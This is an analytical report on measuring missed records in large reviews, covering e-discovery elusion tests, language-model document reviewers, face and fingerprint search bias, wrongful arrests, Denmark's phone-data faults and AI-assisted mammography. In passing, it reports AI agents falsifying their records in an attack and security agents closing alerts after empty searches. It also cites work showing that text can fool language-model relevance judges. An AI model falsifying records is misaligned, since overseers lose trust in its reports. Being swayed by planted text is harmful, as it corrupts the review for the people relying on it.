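The calculation also assumes that the sample's readers recognise every relevant document. If they recognise only three quarters of them, as the analyst did in the million-entry example, the upper bound rises from 900 to 1,200. Having someone other than the original reviewers read the sample would help, because the original reviewers may repeat their mistakes. The test also can't detect scope errors.

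This is usually enough for bulk disclosure. With 91% recall, the other side receives most of the evidence, and important events often appear in several emails or reports. At the Verizon review's cost of $8.50 per document, reading the remaining 900,000 documents would cost about $7.7 million. Even if they included all 900 possible misses, finding each one would cost $8,500, which a court could reasonably consider disproportionate in an ordinary lawsuit.

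The test is of little use when the case depends on a single document. A sample of 3,000 has only a 1 in 300 chance of including a particular document from a pile of 900,000. People would have to read 855,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including it. The decisive document may also be unusually hard to find, since a person with something to hide may avoid the obvious words. Investigators in such a case would do better to read everything that a few key people wrote around the dates that matter, whatever score the model gave it.

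If the sample does contain relevant documents, the team can use them to improve the search. Oehrle's *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery* recommends sampling for this purpose as well as for measuring quality. The team then needs a new sample to test the improved search, because the old one no longer gives an independent result.

### Language models as reviewers

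A language model can judge documents from a written description of what is relevant, without thousands of labelled examples. In June 2026, Keeling and colleagues published a test for the law firm Redgrave, using 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid industry records. They compared two products from the software company Relativity: aiR, which uses a language model, and an older tool that learns from people's labels. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. Measured against the expert's judgments, aiR had 88% recall and 29% precision, while the process using the older tool had 64% recall and 39% precision.

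Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and argue that this comparison is unfair. With the older tool, a document counted as found only if junior contract lawyers also judged it relevant, whereas aiR's classification was final. Comparing the two under the same rule changes the result.

| Recall | Software decides alone | Contract lawyers must agree |
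|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older tool | 97% | 64% |

Requiring the lawyers' agreement lowered recall by about 30 percentage points with either tool. Overall, the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers accepted, so some apparent misses may reflect different views of relevance. But if the expert was right, the lawyers caused most of the misses, much as the hasty analyst did in the million-entry example.

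The 97% figure makes the older tool look better than it was because it counts every document that the lawyers reviewed in the tool's order, 34,409 of the 45,004. Handing all of these over would mean producing 76% of the collection with a precision of about 9%. The language model reached 88% recall by flagging only about 22% of the collection, an advantage over the older tool used this way.

Cormack and Grossman make a stronger case for a simpler alternative. They trained a conventional model on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, and its results were about as good as aiR's. Converting the documents into a suitable form took less than an hour, and training and running the model then took 8 seconds on ordinary hardware. The model's overlap with the expert was 36%, slightly higher than the 32% for the lawyers who had labelled its examples. This can happen if a model learns the general pattern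 in people's decisions without copying their occasional mistakes. aiR came closest to the expert, with an overlap of 42% on its stricter setting.

The researchers have an interest in this result, because they developed the method behind the simpler model. The test also covers only one legal matter, and Redgrave keeps its instructions to aiR confidential. The opioid lawsuits received heavy press coverage, so the result may not carry over to a case without any. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) also favours models trained on a particular topic, as its title indicates.

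Language models can change their answers when they read the same document twice. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions on 1,131 records for a review of research literature. The runs agreed on 91.7% of the records. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, each run found about 83%, but 29 were found by only one run. Keeping every record that either run selected would have raised that share to 87%.

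The gain was small because both runs missed the same 40 records, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent.

Newer models also sometimes give different labels when the same prompt is rerun. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 70 prompts five times each. On average, two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 4.6% of the time with GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's own service, and 8.1% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's. The 95% intervals are wide (roughly 1% to 9% and 4% to 13%), and the rates may differ for legal documents. Still, a lawyer who reruns a review to defend it in court should expect some labels to change.

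*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of language models reading contracts, found that models sometimes repeated the same wrong answer every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, was correct in all twelve of its responses on only 21 of 30 test items. The title of *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) suggests that text can also mislead models into raising false alarms.

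Lawyers can use the elusion test on the documents a language model discards, as they would with older tools. People should read the sample, because the same model would probably reject the same relevant documents again, and the test would undercount them. It also matters who reads it, since the contract lawyers in the Redgrave test rejected a third of what the expert wanted. An expert who knows the case can read 3,000 documents in about 25 hours at 30 seconds each, which is little work compared with the full review.

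## Fingerprint and face searches

Police forces and passport offices search large databases to identify a fingerprint or face. An investigator with a fingerprint from a burglary is looking for one person, and a false alarm can send somebody else to jail. The risk is lower in document review, where lawyers want to find most of several thousand relevant records and a single false alarm usually does little harm.

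Fingerprint and face searches work the same way. The investigator submits an image of unknown origin, such as a mark from a window frame or a still from a security camera. The system compares it with the records in the database and returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar records and often gives each a similarity score. A person then compares each candidate with the original image and decides whether the two match, do not match, or are too unclear to judge.

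A fingerprint or face search returns a ranked list of candidates even if the right person is not in the database. Everyone on the list is then a look-alike, so the gap in the data can lead investigators to identify the wrong person as well as miss the right one. In a log search, the same scope error would leave them with nothing to find.

### Moving the true match in a fingerprint list

Fingerprint examiners may expect the first candidate listed by an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) to be the most likely match, and look less carefully at the rest. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports a test of this on 23 working examiners, who believed they were doing ordinary casework. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, with 10 or 20 candidates per mark, and had to judge every candidate.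 That came to 2,400 comparisons per examiner and 55,200 in all. Dror and colleagues also published the report's first experiment as a journal article in 2012.

About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. They gave different examiners the same mark with the match in different positions, so they could compare how examiners treated the same pair of prints in each position.

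Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it came first than when it was in any other position. However, they missed it about equally often in every position: 26% of the time in first place, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% in last place. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Overall, examiners missed 502 of 1,832 true matches (27%), either by ruling them out or calling them inconclusive.

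Examiners who worked quickly did seem to miss more matches when these were ranked below first place. In the researchers' statistical model, doubling the time spent on a comparison was associated with about one-third lower odds of a miss for lower-ranked matches and about one-fifth lower odds for matches ranked first (assuming the model uses natural logarithms). Dror and Wertheim conclude that the ranking causes misses by shortening the time that examiners give to lower candidates. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that ranking affects time, because the researchers randomised the position of the match but not how long each examiner took. An examiner may have been quick because the mark showed too little detail.

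False identifications were rare. There were 49, or 12 after the researchers excluded lists in which an examiner had recorded more than one identification, possibly by pressing the wrong button. The false identifications clustered on the first two candidates. Some clustering would occur without bias, since the non-matching prints stayed in the system's order and those at the top looked most like the mark. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications happened even when the true match was lower on the same list. The 20-candidate lists contained four such cases, but none remain after the possible button errors are excluded.

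Dror and Wertheim ran two further experiments with new prints.

| Experiment | True matches shown | Missed | False identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Position of the match changed | 1,832 | 502 (27%) | 49 |
| 2. Scores changed, some lists shuffled | 1,224 | 304 (25%) | 31 |
| 3. Position, scores and order changed | 1,832 | 285 (16%) | 22 |

In the second experiment, false identifications again clustered near the top of the list, although the analysis pooled shuffled lists with unshuffled ones. In the third, the position of the match had no significant effect on the time spent or the overall share of misses. Together, the three experiments are fair evidence that a ranking can draw attention to the top of a list, but they don't show that it reliably makes examiners miss more matches.

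Any such misses would also be less common in everyday work, because the system usually puts the true match first. The study had no group working without AFIS, so it couldn't measure the tool's net effect on errors. AFIS must greatly reduce misses overall, since nobody could compare a mark by hand with tens of millions of prints. Dror and Wertheim accept that AFIS has been effective in solving crimes.

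One proposed remedy is to hide the scores and shuffle the list. The 2023 paper *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint unit that is considering this. The unit already withholds names and requires examiners to analyse the mark before they see any candidate. But shuffling may lead examiners to miss more matches. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, the odds of missing a match were almost 50% higher in shuffled lists, though the third found no such difference. If the system's ranking is usually right, an examiner who can't see it may spend less time on the best candidate.

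### Larger databases and closer look-alikes

Examiners in these experiments may have made few false identifications because the database held only about 3,000 people's prints. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, a 2014 paper, explains that a search of a larger database is more likely to find the true match but also more likely to find a nearly identical print from someone else.

Suppose an unrelated print has a one in ten million chance (an invented figure) of looking close enough to deceive an examiner. A search of 3,000 prints would turn up such a look-alike about once in 3,300 searches, while a search of 30 million would turn up an average of three per search. Dror and Wertheim give a real example, the false identification of a suspect in the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The two prints were remarkably similar, and examiners compared them only because AFIS had searched tens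 of millions of prints. Dror and Wertheim doubt that examiners have adjusted how much similarity they require before declaring a match, and none of the dozens of laboratories they looked at seemed to have guidelines on this.

### Passport officers and face searches

The same problem affects face searches, where the person checking the list makes far more mistakes. White, Dunn and colleagues (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015) tested a search that the Australian Passport Office uses to catch people applying under a second name. The software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar. Half of the test lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant, often many years old, and participants had to pick it out or say it was absent.

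| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The ordinary passport officers checked an average of 60 such lists a day and did no better than people with no training. Years of service made no measurable difference. The specialists made fewer false alarms, but they missed as many true matches as everyone else. Their advantage may come from training, feedback or natural ability, but seven specialists are too few to tell which. All three groups had only 18 seconds per list, which probably hurt the specialists most because their work normally allows time for a detailed comparison.

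In a separate benchmark, the same software placed the right person among its top eight candidates in about 90% of searches. White and colleagues suggest halving such figures to estimate the combined accuracy of the software and its user, which gives about 45% here. This estimate is rough because half of the candidate lists in their test contained no match. Still, the user caused more misses than the software, as the contract lawyers did in document review.

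The software also made the person's job harder. In an earlier experiment, where people had chosen the ten faces on each list from a small collection, participants were wrong only 30% of the time. The passport photographs were taken further apart in time, which explains some of the difference. But people also did badly on lists with no match, where ageing was irrelevant, probably because the software had found good look-alikes.

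White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If officers wrongly picked a face from half of the lists without a match, 400 applications would produce about 200 false alarms and at most one real fraud. Officers who almost never see a match would probably become much more reluctant to pick anyone. False alarms would then fall but misses would rise, as research on checking identity photographs also suggests. Without the software, though, nobody would have time to search a million photographs for an applicant's second passport.

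### How a stated match changes what people see

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how people judge face pairs when shown an earlier decision. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces. Some saw no earlier decision, while others saw a label reading "same person" or "different people" and were told it came from a computer or another human. The labels were right half the time.

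| Label on the pair | Different people judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before people called them the same. They did not distract people from the faces, since people could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones about as well as they could without labels. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the errors caused by wrong labels roughly offset the errors prevented by correct ones.

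An accurate algorithm would do better than that. If its labels were right for 95% of pairs and people responded as they did here, false alarms would fall from 19% to about 17% and misses from 30% to about 28%. Both gains are small and within the study's margin of error. However, a candidate list contains only suggested matches. Putting an innocent person on it is in effect a weak "same person" label, and nothing on the list pushes the reviewer toward "different person."

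In a 2024 study, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, an algorithm's help made people better at catching rare mismatches, such as a traveller using another person's passport, but could also bias them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, published in October 2025, found that people relied on the algorithm more when they had to hurry. Time pressure therefore appears to increase automation bias in face matching, though the wider research on this is ambiguous.

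*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) compared the effect of the system's scores with that of a candidate's background. In one task, 149 members of the public looked at a robber's face and three candidates, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the candidate with the lowest (3.2). But when they had to identify the robber, they chose each candidate about equally often.

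In a second task, the candidates came with random biographical details. Of the 84 participants who named someone, 51% chose the man with previous convictions for similar crimes, 26% chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% chose a former member of the Coast Guard. The stated criminal record therefore influenced decisions more than the computer's score did. However, the comparison is confounded because the faces were all white in one task and all Black in the other. Most participants also failed an attention check.

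None of the six candidates was the robber, yet 74% of participants in the first task and 57% in the second accused one of them. Real investigators may be more cautious, but many have little training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

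### Bias from case information

Information about a case, such as a criminal record, can bias an examiner even when no search tool is used. Stewart and Kukucka describe an early study in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier decisions after the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

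Information about a case can also affect what examiners find in digital evidence. Sunde and Dror (2021) gave digital forensics examiners the same evidence file but different information about the case, and the examiners reached different findings. Digital forensics is closer to log review than fingerprint comparison is, because examiners search a large body of records and decide which traces matter. An examiner who expects guilt may look longer in some places and read more into an ambiguous file.

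Researchers who compare AI-assisted review with an imagined neutral expert will therefore blame the tool for some errors that people would have made anyway. The experiment by Howard and colleagues supports this, since labels influenced people equally whether they thought a computer or a human had provided them. More volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%), but the labels swayed them just as much. A tool could even reduce bias from case information if it ranked records without access to the detectives' theory, though whoever checked its results would also need to be unaware of that theory.

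### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In August 2024, deputies in Florida arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers on a charge of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, about 300 miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. In June 2026, Dillon sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Most of the details below are his side's allegations, which no court has tested. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

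The first mistake came before any search, when the officer who went to the restaurant in November 2023 photographed the security video on the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy (Reason, *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*, 2026). The images had low resolution and showed the man's face partly in shadow and at an angle. The investigating officer compared them with jail booking photographs and the sex offender registry and found no match. Weeks later, with no leads, he sent the images to other agencies.

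The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then searched a system maintained by the Pinellas County sheriff. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that the system returns a list of possible matches, and that Dillon was on it with a score of 93%. Such a score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the video. That probability also depends on whether the man's photograph was in the database. The lawsuit points out that every candidate on the list was wrong if his photograph was not there.

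Dillon's lawyer, Nathan Wessler, describes the result as a lead, meaning that the police still had to establish whether Dillon was the man in the video. They put his photograph in a lineup, and a restaurant employee picked it out. The police then obtained an arrest warrant based on the face match and the employee's choice. Reason overlooks the lineup when it calls the match the only evidence against Dillon. The lineup added little, though, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the video, so a witness who remembered that man would be likely to choose Dillon, guilty or not.

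The police also had evidence that suggested Dillon was not the suspect. A search of licence-plate readers found no sign of his vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived five hours away. When the police telephoned Dillon in 2023, he denied involvement and told them about a distinctive scar running from his hairline to his nose.

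Investigators could have made other checks but, according to the lawsuit, did not. The suspect had been picking up food ordered in advance, so McDonald's probably had an account name or payment details. Earlier footage of a regular customer might have shown his face more clearly. With a warrant, investigators could also have obtained location data from Dillon's phone. More than two months after the arrest, Dillon's lawyer supplied evidence that he had been at work on the day in question.

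The software made an error that no ordinary investigation would have made, since nothing else connected Dillon with Jacksonville Beach. But a candidate list is bound to contain innocent people, and the police could have cleared him with a few routine enquiries. If the allegations are accurate, the police made a commission error by acting on the match when their own searches contradicted it. If they stopped looking for the actual offender, they may also have missed him.

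### Policies against arrest on a match alone

Police who use face recognition reply that its leads have solved cases and that department policies forbid an arrest based on a match alone. Both claims can be true, but a face search is most valuable when investigators have a picture and no name, because they might otherwise never identify the person. In those cases they may also have little other evidence to check the match against. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to count the cases solved through face searches and estimate how many the police would have solved anyway.

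The policies exist, but lawsuits suggest that some officers don't follow them. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of presenting a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the department's policy treats face matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not establish what the detective did.

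Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the face match came from Clearview AI software licensed to the police in West Fargo, while the detective who sought the warrant worked for neighbouring Fargo. The lawsuit says that West Fargo and state policies prohibit officers from relying on a match alone. When one agency runs the search and another makes the arrest, it may be unclear whose rules apply and who has to check the result.

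Some police departments, including the one in Reno, Nevada, have no policy on face recognition. In 2023 a Reno casino's face recognition system identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. A police officer arrested him even though he was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer suspected a conspiracy involving the state's motor vehicle department, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration. The lawsuit alleges that the department's officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on such matches.

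*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (CBS News, 2026), a report on Dillon's lawsuit, counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This count can't give an error rate because the report doesn't include the total number of arrests that followed a face search, and a wrongful arrest may never become public if the person takes a plea deal or can't find a lawyer. Lawsuits also cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they show that a written policy does not guarantee a check, but not how often officers skip it.

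Dillon's case also shows that police can satisfy such a policy without properly testing the match, since the lineup technically meant that they did not rely on the software alone. A stronger rule would require evidence that does not depend on what the person looks like, such as a payment record or phone location, before anyone applies for a warrant. A department could measure compliance by randomly sampling its face searches and recording, for each arrest that followed, what independent evidence the police had beforehand and whether the case held up.

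## Denmark's faulty phone-location data

Phone-location records, which could have helped to test the face match against Robert Dillon, also pass through software before an investigator sees them. In 2019, Danish police discovered that one of their own programs had for years dropped or altered some of the phone data they used to place people near crimes. The program only rearranged spreadsheets and did not use AI. It changed the data unintentionally, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which falsified their records. Investigators who check a tool's output against a record that the tool has already changed will not find the error.

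### From the mast to the map

When someone makes a call or sends a text, the phone connects to a cell on a nearby mast. The operator records the numbers involved, the time, and the cells the phone used at the start and end. Danish operators must keep these records for a year. *Redegørelse om teledatasagen* (2019), a joint account by the National Police and the Director of Public Prosecutions, explains that police normally need a court order and request the data through a national unit called the Telecentre. Four operators supply the data as spreadsheets in which each row is one call, message or other activity.

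The operators used different column names and coordinate systems because Danish rules did not require a common format. From November 2010, the Telecentre therefore kept each original file and used a program to convert a copy to a standard layout. It sent investigators both files, and they could use the converted one, which was easier to work with, to draw maps and timelines.

The conversion program probably prevented some errors too, since an investigator combining files from four operators by hand could easily misread a column or put a mast in the wrong place. Nobody appears to have measured how many it prevented.

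### The faults

Some of the faults arose in the police program and others in the data that the operators supplied.

| Fault | Period | Effect | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer sent unfinished files | 2012 to March 2019 | Missing rows | Operator's original file |
| Update made the program skip parts of files | From about May 2013 | Missing rows | Operator's original file |
| Program left out services such as call forwarding | November 2016 to June 2018 | Missing rows | Operator's original file |
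| Program mistranslated mast coordinates | Parts of 2015 and 2016 | Masts moved by 100 to 220 metres | Operator's original file |
| Operators left out some calls made over 4G or wifi | Parts of 2017 to 2019 | Missing calls | A separate record, such as a phone tap |
| Operators listed masts at wrong addresses | Various | Masts in the wrong place | A visit to the mast |

The Telecentre had built the timer to get data to investigators quickly. When the time ran out, the program sent whatever it had converted so far. From 2017 the limit was one hour. The program should have sent a complete file afterwards, but it did not always do so. The 2013 update made this worse by slowing the program down. Very large files ran out of time, and so did small ones that had to wait in a queue. Irish Legal News' *Denmark* describes a phone that made five calls in an hour, but the converted data showed only four.

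A missing call record can hurt either side in a trial, since the call might have placed a suspect near the crime or supported an alibi. In July 2019 the Director of Public Prosecutions warned prosecutors to be very careful about treating missing records as proof that nobody had used the phone. Triage agents made a similar mistake when they closed security alerts after a search returned no results.

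The coordinate fault affected nearly 350 deliveries of data. The Telecentre at first considered it unimportant for individual cases, because phone data shows which mast a phone used, not exactly where the phone was. That is reasonable for a mast that covers a wide area, but in a city, a shift of 200 metres could make a phone's route look more or less consistent with a suspect's account.

### Which comparison reveals the error

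A map drawn from the converted file contains the same errors as the file, such as missing calls and misplaced masts, so comparing the two will not reveal them. An investigator can find these errors only by comparing the converted file with the operator's original data.

Danish investigators had the original file all along because the Telecentre sent it with the converted one. In November 2018, the Telecentre added an instruction to its guide telling investigators to check that the two files had the same number of rows, but it did not draw their attention to the change.

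Counting rows is quick but catches only some of the faults. The program deliberately removed duplicates and blank rows, so a difference in the count could be a false alarm. Wrong mast coordinates do not change the number of rows. When police districts began reviewing old cases in June 2019, their instructions relied on row counts, which could not have revealed the coordinate fault. That fault became known the following month, after North Zealand Police contacted the Telecentre about a case from 2016. The Telecentre had noticed and corrected it in November 2016, apparently without telling the districts.

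Even the operator's file is not always a reliable standard. A phone tap recorded a call that did not appear in the operator's data, which led police to discover that 4G and wifi calls were missing. In an earlier case, somebody drawing a map noticed that a phone seemed to jump between masts faster than anyone could travel. Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark* describes phones connected to several masts at once, sometimes hundreds of kilometres apart. A shift of 200 metres does not stand out on a map the way errors that large do.

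### How the police discovered the fault

Investigators complained to the Telecentre about missing data in February, May, August and September 2018. The Telecentre treated most such complaints as user errors or temporary technical problems and converted the files again. In November, after an unexplained gap in the data for a large investigation, it checked 60 randomly chosen cases. Most were correct, but a few converted files differed from the originals by up to four rows. The Telecentre concluded that there was no general fault and blamed the gap on the size of the files in the large investigation.

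The sample had probably given a fair picture of the problem, but the Telecentre misinterpreted this evidence of a general fault. An independent control group, chaired by a high court judge, later supervised the review of criminal cases. According to its final report, *Afrapportering april 2021* (Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen, 2021), an automated comparison found faults in 1,939 of about 38,000 data requests, affecting 869 of roughly 10,000 cases, or about 9%. At that rate, a sample of 60 cases would contain about five faulty ones.

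A second complaint in February 2019 led to a systematic check, and the Telecentre removed the timer on March 8. A few days later, a senior police officer guessed that about 100 cases might be affected. By June the police had told defence lawyers that 10,776 cases needed checking. A chief superintendent said that recovered data might help with unsolved crimes, according to The Local's *Danish police data error may have caused wrong convictions* (2019).

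Deloitte's *Undersøgelse af Rigspolitiets håndtering af historiske teledata* (2019) presents the results of an outside review the police commissioned that August. According to the control group's report, Deloitte judged the police systems for storing and processing phone data wholly inadequate. CPH Post's *Danish Data Protection Agency slams National Police for breaching data protection laws* (2021) reports that the agency expressed "serious criticism" of the National Police in 2021 over data protection violations.

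### Two months without phone data in court

Prosecutors learned of the coordinate fault on August 15, 2019. Until then, missing rows had seemed to be the only conversion problem. On August 18, the police told prosecutors about several errors in the operators' own data. The Director of Public Prosecutions immediately barred prosecutors from using phone data at trials and detention hearings until October 18. Police could still use it in investigations, with caution.

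Prosecutors had to postpone trials that depended on the data. They also had to review the case of everyone in pre-trial detention and release anyone whose detention they could not justify without the data. Irish Legal News and Privacy International both report that 32 people were released. The remaining evidence, or the length of the delay, did not justify keeping them in custody, but they were not necessarily innocent, and the data in their cases was not necessarily wrong.

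### What the reviews found about convictions

In 2020, a special task force reviewed about 5,000 convictions, giving priority to those that had led to prison or deportation. Staff first read the court records to see whether phone data could have affected the outcome, and examined the data itself only if it could have. They did not recommend reopening any convictions. Police districts also reassessed 840 unsolved cases of serious crimes against people, and the corrected data did not lead to charges in any of them.

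The control group examined about 120 of the task force's cases and agreed with the result every time. This is good evidence that the task force did not overlook wrongful convictions on a large scale, but the sample alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5%, or roughly 125 of the 5,000 cases. The true number is probably much lower, because most cases had no conversion fault and phone data was usually only one part of the evidence.

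Denmark's Special Court of Revision also received thirteen requests to reopen convictions. By late April 2021, it had rejected eleven and shelved one, and one was pending. In the shelved case, the task force had found errors that could have affected the outcome but concluded that they did not meet the legal conditions for reopening. The foreword to the control group's report therefore slightly overstates the findings when it states that the review found no case in which errors could have mattered.

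The review was itself incomplete. In February 2020, the task force realised that the Telecentre had not given it access to the original data in every case. That summer it learned of an archive of intermediate files from which staff could restore more data. Both omissions were scope errors, and the task force had to re-examine cases it had already finished. In 24 cases, neither the original nor the converted data was still available. The Justice Ministry also ended the review without systematically checking convictions outside the priority groups, such as those that led only to fines or suspended sentences.

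These results do not support the early fear that many innocent people had gone to prison because of the software. The faults still delayed trials, and police and prosecutors spent more than a year checking old cases because of them. Comparing the files automatically before sending them to investigators would have taken far less work.

### How courts treat evidence from computers

Danish authorities now prepare control and validation reports for criminal cases that involve phone data. In England and Wales, by contrast, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act. The older common-law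 presumption about machines then applied to computers.

The presumption saves courts from hearing proof that every till or telephone exchange worked. Critics object that it puts the burden on defendants, who rarely have access to the system's error logs or source code. They often cite the Post Office scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could cause such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

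A branch manager could see that the till held less cash than Horizon's balance showed, but needed the detailed transaction records to tell whether the balance was wrong. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate properly and to disclose known problems with Horizon. The presumption was therefore only part of the cause, but it made it easier for the prosecution to rely on Horizon without proving that it worked. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by legislation.

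Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025.

In the United States, a federal judicial committee has proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party offering it would have to meet similar standards by showing that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

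Public comment on the proposal closed in February 2026, and the rule was not in force in late 2026. Under the normal procedure, the earliest it could take effect was December 2027, and only if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approved it and Congress did not intervene.

Rule 707 might not cover a fault like the Danish one. A face-recognition score resembles an expert's opinion, but changing the layout of a phone record does not obviously involve an opinion. A court might treat the converted file as an ordinary record and apply the existing authentication rules, which let a party describe the process and show that it produces accurate results. Either way, the defence would need the operator's original file to discover that a call was missing.

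## Breast screening with AI-sorted images

Investigators rarely learn how many relevant records they missed. The Danish police could count theirs because the Telecentre had kept most of the operators' original files. Tumours missed in breast screening can often be counted too, because many grow until they cause symptoms, and the diagnosis is then recorded in a cancer registry. Radiologists also face much the same task as log analysts. They interpret hundreds of images a week, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes, and most show no sign of cancer.

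Researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women in which they used an AI system to decide how much human reading each woman's images received. They then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

### How the trial divided the reading

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray examination of the breasts. The Swedish trial, called MASAI, tested whether AI could show where one reader was enough. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

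1. After each examination, a computer assigned the woman at random to the AI group or the comparison group.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
3. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10.
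4. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks and then turned them on.
5. The program singled out the riskiest 1%. The radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Two radiologists also read the few hundred examinations that the program failed to score, so a failure of the tool led to more human attention. In contrast, the security agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues tended to close an alert when their searches found nothing.

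### Fewer readings and more cancers found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

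| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. This saved about 970 hours if they read 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. The radiologists also found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms.

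The effect on interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12% fewer per woman, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded, but they did not show that it lowers the rate. Some coverage missed this. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant, and the title of Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reverses the result.

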